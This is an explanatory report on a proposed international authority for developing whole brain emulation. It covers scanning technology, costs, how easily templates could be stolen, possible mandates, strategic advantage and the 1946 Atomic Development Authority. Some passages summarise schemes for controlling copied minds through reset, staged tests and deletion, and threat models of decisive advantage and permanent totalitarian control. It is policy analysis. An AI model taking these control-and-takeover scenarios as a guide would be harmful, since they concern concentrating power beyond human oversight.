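# An International Joint Development Authority for Whole Brain Emulation

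## What would a joint brain emulation authority own and do?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying the working structure of a particular brain into software, closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. No one has yet done this for any animal. If it worked for a human, each running copy (an emulation) could remember, reason and work much as the original person did, and might itself be a person. A joint development authority would be a body whose member states together own and run a project to develop this technology, roughly as European states run CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

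No published charter or treaty proposal for such a body has turned up. The most likely place for one is the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a two-day meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire. They compared scanning methods, discussed how much computing power a human brain needs, and voted grants to three small projects. The record contains very little on governance, and its summaries of the talks include no scheme for owning the results jointly. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the field's 2008 roadmap, urged colleagues to think about ethics and security early, and Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, stressed the confidentiality of technical insights. Any account of an emulation authority's property and powers is therefore an inference, partly from the technology and partly from joint bodies in atomic energy, physics and AI.

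### From a brain to a running copy

"Emulation" has a strict meaning in this field. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation must match them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

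Researchers first record the activity of as many of a laboratory animal's neurons as they can while it is alive. After its death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent in diapers, so that synapses, the contacts between neurons, are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It also preserves chemical labels that electron microscopy mostly misses. Both methods destroy the brain and leave a scan, a record of its structure from which an emulation might be built.

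Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron through the stack. People have to correct its mistakes, where it has split one cell into pieces or merged two cells into one. Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* puts this proofreading at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the whole brain.

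A wiring diagram alone is not enough to model a brain's activity. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), not how strong each synapse is, how much current it passes and with what delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to supply these from the recordings made in life, molecular labels, the literature or guesswork. The recordings may one day be enough for small animals, but they almost certainly won't be for mammals in the near term, and Schons expects researchers to infer the behaviour of cells from structure and molecules alone. He calls that approach speculative, and it is probably the weakest step in building an emulation.

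Once the parameters are set, each neuron is modeled by a small set of equations, which a computer updates many times a second while passing signals between the neurons. The model also needs a virtual or robotic body to sense and act. A template is a finished emulation that its owners store so they can start copies from it.

Researchers then have to check the model. They can test whether it predicts neural activity that they held back when fitting it, or put it in a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Neither test has an agreed pass mark. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the field has no consensus on what "good enough" means, and Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, called in 2026 for shared success criteria. An authority would almost certainly need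 such criteria, because its treaty would have to define what its members jointly own.

### Where the field stands in late 2026

Scientists have a complete wiring diagram of a female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In September 2026 they published one of a male's entire central nervous system, which includes the brain and nerve cord. The male map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It is the largest brain map to date, as Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* notes, and anyone can download it.

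In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used such a map to build about the simplest model possible of the fly brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, based the strength of each connection on its synapse count, and multiplied all the strengths by a single constant that they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network and set off the feeding response. Firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also handled a grooming circuit, though most of its neurons stayed silent throughout.

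In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems put this model into a virtual body and released a video of a fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Its chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. Every 15 milliseconds the software sends sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body, and passes the result to controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand. Learning, hunger, hormones and changes in wiring are largely missing, and vision so far has little effect on the fly's behaviour.

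Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington answered with a control experiment. Her team connected the connectome of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk. Walking is therefore poor evidence that a model contains a fly's brain. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the system was not a full copy of a fly. Hobbyists used the male connectome to play video games within days of its publication in September, but their demonstrations are no better as evidence. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run the full loop from sensation to movement through the brain.

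The fly's feeding and grooming circuits are still the best evidence. They suggest that wiring alone can produce some reflexes in an animal whose brain differs little between individuals. The reason to copy a particular human would be their memory and learned habits, and the fly models provide almost no evidence about either.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The largest human reconstruction is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders have finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

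### Money, data and computing power

Estimates for mapping a mouse brain have changed quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million and that proofreading would add $7–21 billion, over as many as 17 years. Schons now thinks a full map might take five years and $100 million, because of expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google tracing program that cuts proofreading about eightyfold. Elsewhere in the same essay, he puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. Researchers at the McGovern Institute cite an estimate of 10 to 15 years.

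Every estimate for a human brain is an extrapolation. Schons multiplies the mouse figure by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first wiring diagram and tens of billions for each later one, at current prices for microscopes and storage. His optimistic case for a complete human emulation, which requires more than the wiring diagram, is tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. That is plausible only if those prices keep falling, and he says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. At the Foresight workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome suggested that a brain could be scanned down to every synapse within a year for less than $100 million. A treaty with a fixed budget would be unwise while informed estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

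Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, against about one exabyte for a mouse (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, or a billion terabytes). Compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128. The finished model would be much smaller. Schons estimates that running it with the simplest usable neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and some ten exaflops (ten billion billion operations a second). The bottleneck is moving data between chips. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have already simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has, so the simulation tested the hardware but is little evidence about any brain.

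Schons adds that the first human emulations will probably be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. A joint authority might therefore own composites for years before it had to decide whether it may own a copy of a particular person.

### Digital twins are something else

In November 2026 Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched a project that headlines describe in terms very similar to whole brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it, and that private donors are funding the project with a budget Stanford won't disclose. The team will use a very strong MRI scanner, which resolves activity to about a millimetre, and wearable magnetic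 sensors, which resolve it to about a millisecond. Neither comes close to resolving single neurons, and the project doesn't involve slicing brains.

By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, the result would be a simulation. It would predict how a brain responds to a film or a question, but its internal workings would not have to match the brain's. The Stanford team hopes for more. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), enough non-invasive data might constrain the model until its picture of brain activity rivals that of invasive recordings. The project has yet to test this hypothesis. If it held, twins would be harder to distinguish from emulations, and a treaty that covered only models built from scanned tissue would leave out some of the models it was meant to cover.

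### What the authority could own

The table separates six kinds of property because they differ greatly in how easily someone could steal them. Its entries are inferences from the figures above, since nobody seems to have studied the theft of brain emulations.

| Asset | Can a thief copy it? | Move it? | Hide it? | Delay before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Only by building more | Yes, slowly | Fairly well, among ordinary laboratory microscopes | Years of imaging |
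| Scans | In principle, but the volume is prohibitive | Hardly | No | Years of reconstruction and fitting |
| Reconstruction software | In minutes | Yes | Yes | Days, but useless without a scan |
| Templates | In days | Yes | Yes | Days to weeks, given a large data centre |
| Computers | Only by buying more | With difficulty | Poorly | Days, but useless without a template |
| Patents | They are public already | No need | No | None, for a state that ignores them |

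Owning the best scanners would give an authority little more than a head start. The Wellcome plan needed 20 electron microscopes running for five years to image one mouse brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so the same machines would need about 6,000 years if imaging time grew in proportion. Light microscopes and expanded tissue should be far quicker, but anyone who seized a hall of scanners would still have most of the work ahead. The equipment is also spreading. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, October 2026) describes the plans of Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome and who wants to use the same method across biology.

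Decades of scanning and fitting would produce a template about a million times smaller than the data it came from, and the template would be the item most worth stealing. The raw images of one human brain would fill about 67 million 30-terabyte hard drives at the lower estimate, and still about half a million after the best compression. A simple template, sized by the memory it needs to run, would fit on 35 to 100 of these drives. They could be carried in a few suitcases, or their contents sent over a fast 100-gigabit line in one to three days. More detailed neurons would make the template bigger, but it would still be under nine petabytes at 100 kilobytes per neuron, the top of the usual range in Schons, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

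The fly gives a hint of how soon a thief could run a stolen template. Mineault was already reviewing several public demonstrations eleven days after the male map was published. The people who made them had open files and published models to start from, whereas a careful authority would encrypt its templates. But they had only a map, and a template is a working model that needs no further fitting. The main obstacle would be getting some 20,000 processors, which any state or company with a large AI data centre could probably spare. A thief without them could keep the file and wait, since it would not degrade.

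The reconstruction software matters less than it may seem because much of the know-how is public. The project page of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* alone offers 24 datasets and a cost calculator that shows all its formulas. Schons points instead to the practical skill that people acquire over years or decades of handling tissue and instruments, which no authority can own. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a few dozen resignations might hurt the project more than the loss of a building.

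### Four possible mandates

What the authority does with its property depends on the mandate its members give it. Four mandates seem possible, and they differ mainly in how much they leave for others to do.

The authority could simply fund research. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a serious attempt at emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's. The member states would share the bill, and the grant holders would publish as they do now. The authority would own almost nothing, so there would be little to seize or quarrel over, but it would have no control over who builds the first human template.

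The authority could instead run a shared laboratory. Schons sketches a "Brain Fab" with departments for imaging, recording, animals and computing at one site, which is the version closest to CERN. The authority would own the scanners and computers and, unless its statutes provided otherwise, the scans. Members could continue their own projects at home. A laboratory mandate would not settle what happens to the results. Connectomics researchers usually give their data away. The fly consortium released its whole dataset, and Stanford promises free access to its data and models. If a joint laboratory did the same with a human template, every non-member would get it too.

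Under a template mandate, the authority would hold every human template produced by its own laboratory or its members' institutes, and members would run copies on agreed terms. National laboratories could keep their scanners, their software and even their scans. This mandate is attractive because only a few petabytes of data and the computers allowed to decrypt them would need guarding. But research would have to switch from open to secret somewhere between emulating a fly and emulating a human, and the founders would have to specify where. They would also need rules for composites and for digital twins that had become too accurate.

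The strongest option is a legal monopoly, under which members would forbid anyone on their territory to build human emulations outside the authority. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have had a similar monopoly on dangerous atomic work. A monopoly on emulation would be harder to enforce because emulation has no clear equivalent of uranium. The microscopes and tracing programs that map a mouse brain would also map a human one, and no government will want to ban mouse research that has medical uses. A workable ban would probably have to depend on scale, for instance by limiting how much human brain tissue a laboratory may image at synaptic resolution. At present prices, scanning a whole human brain would be a vast project that is hard to hide, but secretly running a stolen template would be hard to detect because the facility would look from outside like any other busy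 data centre.

The founders need not choose a permanent mandate. No mammal has been emulated as of 2026, so there is only enough work for a funding body or a shared laboratory. A charter might start with one of these and transfer ownership of templates to the authority after an agreed event, such as the first mouse emulation to pass a specified test. This would give members years to negotiate the terms, but it would also give them reason to dispute the wording of the test, which would affect when the transfer happened.

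## Why would states build it together rather than alone?

The main reason is the power a working human template would give its holder, who could start as many copies of it as they have computers to run. An engineer or a surgeon takes decades to train, but each copy would begin with all the training of the person it came from. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote in the field's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, that the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense, but left the social consequences to later workshops. Some of the writers who took up those consequences concluded that the first state to own a template might gain a lead that no other state could close. If so, any state that doubts it would be first has good reason to want a share in a joint project.

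### From one template to a lasting lead

Copying a template is cheap, but running the copies would be very expensive at first. If one emulation needs about 20,000 graphics processors, as Schons estimates, a data centre with a million of them could run 50 copies. At an assumed $30,000 per processor, each copy would need $600 million of processors, and making it think ten times faster would take at least ten times as much. Hardware prices would have to halve about ten times before a copy cost $600,000. Spread over five years, that is $120,000 a year, roughly a specialist's salary.

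A lot therefore depends on whether the template or cheap computing comes first. If researchers finish the template while computers are still expensive, its owner will have a few dozen remarkable workers, and rivals will have years to respond. If computers are already cheap, the owner could start thousands of copies within days. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, which leaves just enough time for computing prices to halve ten times if they do so every two years.

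Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an owner might make a large workforce of emulations loyal. The owner saves an emulation when it is at its most alert, starts a new copy from that saved state for each short job, and deletes the copy afterwards. Exhaustive tests and staged situations reveal the saved version's loyalties, and no copy lives long enough for its values to drift far. Shulman calls a group of related emulations that accept deletion for a shared aim a superorganism, and thinks such groups could staff an army, a police force or a civil service.

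In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts most of this. He argues that copies adapt to the jobs they do, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An owner who keeps going back to a single saved state may get workers who are good on average but worse at each task than a specialist. He also thinks that contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same cooperation more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied to a life that ends when it can no longer pay for its computer. He grants that copies of one well-trained worker would agree with each other a bit more easily, but sees no reason to expect unity on the scale of a civilisation.

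Neither Hanson nor Shulman had any evidence from real emulations. Their disagreement matters less to a government than it seems, because a state that owned the computers could employ copies on Hanson's terms and still have by far the largest skilled workforce. It would need Shulman's loyal copies mainly for work that people might refuse to do, such as policing their fellow citizens. Under either scheme, the owner would routinely end the lives of copies that may be persons.

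The last step in Shulman's argument is that if economies run on emulations doubled every few weeks, one state that used emulations freely could outgrow all the others and perhaps disarm them, and states with stricter rules might drop those rules to keep up. Suppose two equal economies each start doubling every D months, but one starts L months earlier. Once both are doubling, the first stays 2^(L/D) times as large as the second. A six-month head start with monthly doubling makes it 64 times as large. With yearly doubling it is 1.4 times as large, and at ordinary growth of 4% a year it is about 2% larger. Shulman took the doubling time from economic models. Fast emulations would still have to wait for builders to finish power stations and chip factories, so doublings within weeks seem unlikely in the early years.

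People who study AI have the same doubts about a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because what counts is the gap in capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of such a race could dominate the losers completely. A lead in emulation would also be unusually easy to lose, because templates are so easy to steal. However, *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, suggests that a group ahead in emulation might be able to use its lead to develop advanced AI with little disturbance from others.

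So a lasting lead is possible only if computers are cheap, growth is very fast and the template stays secret. A state could want insurance against such a lead even if it thinks one unlikely.

### What a joint project would gain and lose

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has compared ways of owning a project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States over three alternatives. The last column of the table is this report's inference about how the paper's points apply to emulation.

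| Alternative | What an international AI project gains, per Forethought | What it loses | Does this hold for emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government alone | Limits on any one country's power; legitimacy; likelier sharing of benefits; perhaps a bigger lead, so more room to pause | Speed and competence, through bureaucracy; security, through more parties | Mostly. Any bigger lead would come from pooling scarce specialists |
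| Regulated companies | A likelier monopoly, so less racing; better security | Innovation; protection against concentrated power | The risk of concentrated power does. There is little racing to prevent yet |
| A project led by the UN | Feasibility; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no Security Council stalemate | Legitimacy; probably China's membership | Yes, but legitimacy counts for more, since emulations may be persons |

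Forethought also expects the United States to welcome help with the cost, but this is a weaker motive for emulation. Forethought projects that the largest AI training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, while Schons estimates $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram. The United States, China or a very large company could pay for the diagram without partners. If ten members split the cost equally over 20 years, each would pay $500 million a year, which most rich countries could afford. Cost sharing would therefore attract middle-sized states, which could not otherwise expect to own a template.

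Great powers would need other reasons to join. In the AI plan, the countries that make essential chips and chipmaking machines can threaten to withhold them from the United States if it builds alone. That threat would work against a national emulation project only once the project needed large numbers of chips to run copies. While the work was mostly slicing and photographing tissue, a state with its own microscopes could ignore the threat.

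Joint control might also protect members from their own leaders. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider a scenario in which the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it governs the world in practice. They assume for illustration that a democratic country has a 20% chance of having a leader with authoritarian impulses. If taking over the project required such leaders in four countries to conspire, the chance of all four countries having one would be 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%. This calculation assumes that no member has enough votes to act alone and that the four chances are independent, but allied democracies often shift politically in the same direction at about the same time. The protection is probably real, but much smaller than the calculation implies.

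Avoiding a race is a good reason to develop AI jointly, but it is a doubtful reason to do the same for emulation, because emulation laboratories give most of their data away. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a 2013 paper by Eth and colleagues that treats whether the field's culture will be cooperative or competitive as one of its two biggest uncertainties. Eth and colleagues thought moderate cooperation most likely. Governments that justified a joint authority by talking of decisive advantage could push the field towards competition.

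The ability to pause carries over better. 80,000 Hours expects researchers to emulate simple animals such as the roundworm well before humans, which would give some warning, and an authority could stop for a year after emulating its first mouse without losing much. It would most need to be able to pause after creating the first human template. Shulman expects competing owners to alter their emulations for higher output, even at some risk of insanity or changed values, because an owner who refused would be undercut by the others. A single joint owner could refuse because it would have no competitors to undercut it.

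Shulman also proposes using emulations to police agreements in a way that would be impossible without them. Two states that distrust each other could send out joint inspection teams of copied emulations. The teams would run inside open-source software, both states could see whatever the inspectors saw, and the inspectors could send only short, public messages. The software would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved version, so they would carry no military secrets home. States might admit such inspectors where they would turn human ones away. But they would first need templates and computers that both sides trusted. The method could therefore help enforce a later treaty, but not help negotiate the founding of the authority.

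But Forethought's author worries most that joint development would bring bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. Slow decisions would do less harm in brain emulation than in AI, at least while imaging a brain takes years. Wider access would do more harm than in AI, because every member would want its own scientists near the templates. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that developing emulation openly would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they can't. They leaned towards openness. If they are right, an authority could publish its methods and keep only its templates secret.

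The most serious drawback is the monopoly itself. Shulman observes that the same dependable copies could uphold a liberal constitution or run a permanent totalitarian state. 80,000 Hours adds that digital people don't age or die, so whatever values they enforced might last a very long time. An authority with the sole right to human templates would hold the power its founders wanted to keep from any one state, and its members could use it together against everyone else. Forethought proposes giving non-members shares in the AI project and promising to respect their sovereignty. An emulation authority could offer the same, but outsiders could not enforce the promises.

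### Faster AI from unfinished emulations

Some critics would rather nobody built a human emulation, jointly or alone, because the research may improve AI long before it produces one. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted this as a benefit, saying partial results would be useful in pattern recognition and AI. But in *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom warned that a push for emulation might instead yield neuromorphic AI, which imitates some of the brain's organisation without reproducing any brain faithfully. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he explained that programmers could build such a system without fully understanding it, as a student can pass an exam by copying a classmate. He thought neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before even a crude, distorted emulation.

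The usual reply is that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that researchers need only a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. They could have both and still not know how a brain produces intelligence. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and Randal Koene, the foundation's founder, discussed the problem and concluded that emulation research won't necessarily advance AI much.

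That reply has become less convincing, because a scan doesn't contain those local rules and researchers will have to work them out. The rules for how neurons change during learning would be among the hardest to find, and probably the most useful to an AI company. A project that stalled halfway could release those findings without ever producing an emulation.

A better reply in 2026 is that AI is advancing quickly with little help from neuroscience. Saad (2025) contrasts the impressive progress of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, with modest progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain, which may be decades away. Neuroscience from the 2040s would come too late to speed up AI built in the 2020s. This reply would not hold if governments had slowed AI down by capping the computing power that developers may use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns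 to speak from far fewer words than it takes to train a language model. Developers under a cap would want to know how, so an authority that kept publishing brain research could unintentionally undermine the slowdown.

Bostrom also worried that if emulation succeeded, people would have to survive two transitions, first to emulations and then to advanced AI, which is ultimately the more powerful technology. *Superintelligence 27* suggests the second transition might be gentler because emulations would already be numerous and fast, and the gap between the new AI and the minds trying to control it would be smaller. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, similarly argues that emulation is not a stable end point but may help people build safe AI. 80,000 Hours concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable for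 someone who is pessimistic about other kinds of AI and thinks the work makes emulation much more likely to come first. Few people who follow AI in 2026 could believe that the work makes that much difference to which comes first.

These are all reasons not to speed up emulation, whoever owns it. An authority that took over existing programmes would add little spillover, and might prevent some by publishing wiring diagrams but withholding its models of learning. An authority with $100 billion of new money would add a great deal. Members with AI industries would also press it to share those models, which they would see as part of what they had paid for.

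### Would the authority arrive too late?

International laboratories can take decades to set up. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European one in December 1949. CERN's convention came into force in September 1954, and its first accelerator started up in August 1957, less than eight years after the proposal. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has been far slower. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed a joint fusion project at their summit in November 1985, and the members signed their agreement in November 2006. Under the schedule that ITER announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034, 49 years after the summit.

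If governments proposed an emulation authority this month and moved at CERN's pace, they would have a treaty in force in late 2031 and a working laboratory in the summer of 2034. At ITER's pace, they would sign the treaty in 2047 and open the laboratory in about 2075.

Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even in exchange for the best human team in the world. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

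Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI itself. They translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. They published the update in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The forecast has just changed so much that it could easily change again. But even if it is five years too early, the AI it describes would arrive before a laboratory founded at CERN's pace could open.

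Such AI would supply the fast, copyable workforce that Shulman and Hanson imagined, probably decades before anyone could copy a human brain. A state that already had millions of AI workers would gain little extra power from a template whose copies were so expensive to run. Most of the argument from power would then apply to AI instead of emulations. States might still want to own emulations jointly, but for the sake of the people copied and the copies themselves.

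AI could also make emulation arrive sooner. Suppose that a human emulation is 20 years of work away, half of it analysis and programming and half laboratory work. If AI made the analysis and programming ten times faster but the laboratory work no faster, the project would still take 11 years, long enough to agree a treaty at CERN's pace. If robots and better microscopes made the whole project five times faster, it would take four years, less than CERN's founders needed to bring their convention into force. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that governments should watch how quickly laboratories can image tissue and record from living animals, since those steps are the hardest to speed up.

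A deliberate slowdown in AI would give negotiators more time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That would leave thirteen years, which is enough for a project that moves at CERN's pace but not at ITER's.

The founders could also make the first treaty less demanding. Forethought points out that a small group can agree faster than a large one and invite others later, as happened with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Forethought's draft treaty for AGI is an interim one, which members must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. MacAskill and Hadshar favour interim rules because later negotiators will have had more time to think, and AI to help them. For emulation, an interim charter might only require members to share their scans and to notify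 each other before attempting to emulate a mammal. A few governments could probably agree on this in a year or two.

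## What was the Atomic Development Authority, and why was it never created?

The Atomic Development Authority was a proposed United Nations agency that would have owned the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make material for atomic bombs. Five American consultants designed it in about seven weeks in early 1946. The United States presented a version of their plan to the UN that June, but the proposal had failed by early 1947. The Authority is the closest precedent for an emulation authority with a legal monopoly.

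In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were destructive on a new scale, that there was no adequate defence against them and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out what international control might look like, and the committee appointed a group of consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group. Its other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their proposal, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

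### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants began with the idea most people had at the time, that states would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. But producing atomic power and producing bomb material are largely the same work, so an inspector at a working plant would have to establish what its owners meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the form of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably even students. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone.

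They also expected inspectors to fall behind the technology. An inspector who had never heard of a new way to separate uranium would not recognise a factory that used it. A state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, so a treaty that left dangerous plants under national control would keep creating suspicion until it collapsed.

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If the authority alone could mine uranium, any national mine would be illegal, and its mere existence would be a "red light". The same would apply to a reactor that made plutonium. Inspectors would no longer have to prove what a state intended. A determined state might still camouflage one mine or one plant, but the consultants believed that the whole effort from mine to bomb was too big to hide. If the authority suspected a site it had no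 right to enter, it might present its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the state to let inspectors in.

The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield bomb material, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process. Rich ores of both occurred only under special geological conditions, and neither element had many commercial uses. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron".

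### Dangerous work, safe work and the line between them

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any one of three problems, which were obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or bomb-grade uranium, and making that into a weapon. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though many steps separate it from a bomb. Only the authority would run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors, or do research on atomic explosives. It would spread its plants over several countries so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its soil.

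States and companies could do the rest. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science without limit, and run small research reactors. They could also run large power reactors, which the consultants considered a marginal case, if they used denatured fuel, meaning plutonium or uranium mixed with something that made it unsuitable for explosives but still usable for power. To make a bomb from this fuel, a state would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant from the fuel, and build a weapons plant, which the consultants thought might take two or three years. The fuel for these reactors had to come from dangerous ones, which would generate about as much power themselves, so the authority would have owned roughly half of all atomic electricity.

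*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains how licensing would work in its chapter on the authority's functions (online at Atomic Archive). A state would submit its reactor design for approval and advice, then lease the fuel, which would remain the authority's property. The reactor would have no room for anyone to insert raw uranium and breed plutonium from it. The authority's engineers would visit to help the operators, and while there would see whether anything was wrong.

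Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. The consultants conceded that a complex plant could reverse it, and that someone might one day learn to make explosives from denatured material. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the period for lessons about AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) state that it is not technically possible to make fuel that cannot be used dangerously. The licensed reactors would at best have given the world some warning.

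The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous to move in both directions as knowledge grew. They wanted the authority to study explosives because only the best-informed body in the field could tell when something safe had become dangerous. They wanted the charter to settle the clear cases, but they left open who would decide the rest. Some changes might need the approval of every state, some that of a UN body such as the Security Council, and some only a decision by the authority's own administrators. If every state must agree, any of them can block a change and keep a newly dangerous activity for itself. If administrators decide, states are signing a treaty whose scope others can later widen. The consultants also asked how the authority could take back an activity that states were already carrying on, but said only that they thought such problems manageable.

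### A handover that favoured the state ahead

The authority would have to take over in stages. It would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of the supply. Production plants would come next, and explosives last. The charter might even forbid it to begin some later work until it had certified that it controlled the raw materials.

The United States would release its secrets in a similar order. Acheson's committee distinguished four steps:

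- During the negotiations, it would tell other governments enough to judge whether the plan could work. The committee estimated that this might save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.
- Once the authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
- When the authority was ready to run plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
- Only when it took over research on explosives would it learn how to build a bomb.

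No step had a date, and nothing in the plan fixed when the United States had to stop making bombs.

The consultants acknowledged this effect in their closing section, which Atomic Archive also reproduces. They assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed at any point during the transition, because it would still have plants on its territory. The Soviet Union would have had no such assurance, and by then it might have shown foreign geologists where its uranium was and given up control of it.

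Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made this criticism in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to learn about both before it decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could stop partway having given up very little. They are describing the plan the United States presented in June, but the consultants had already put raw materials first.

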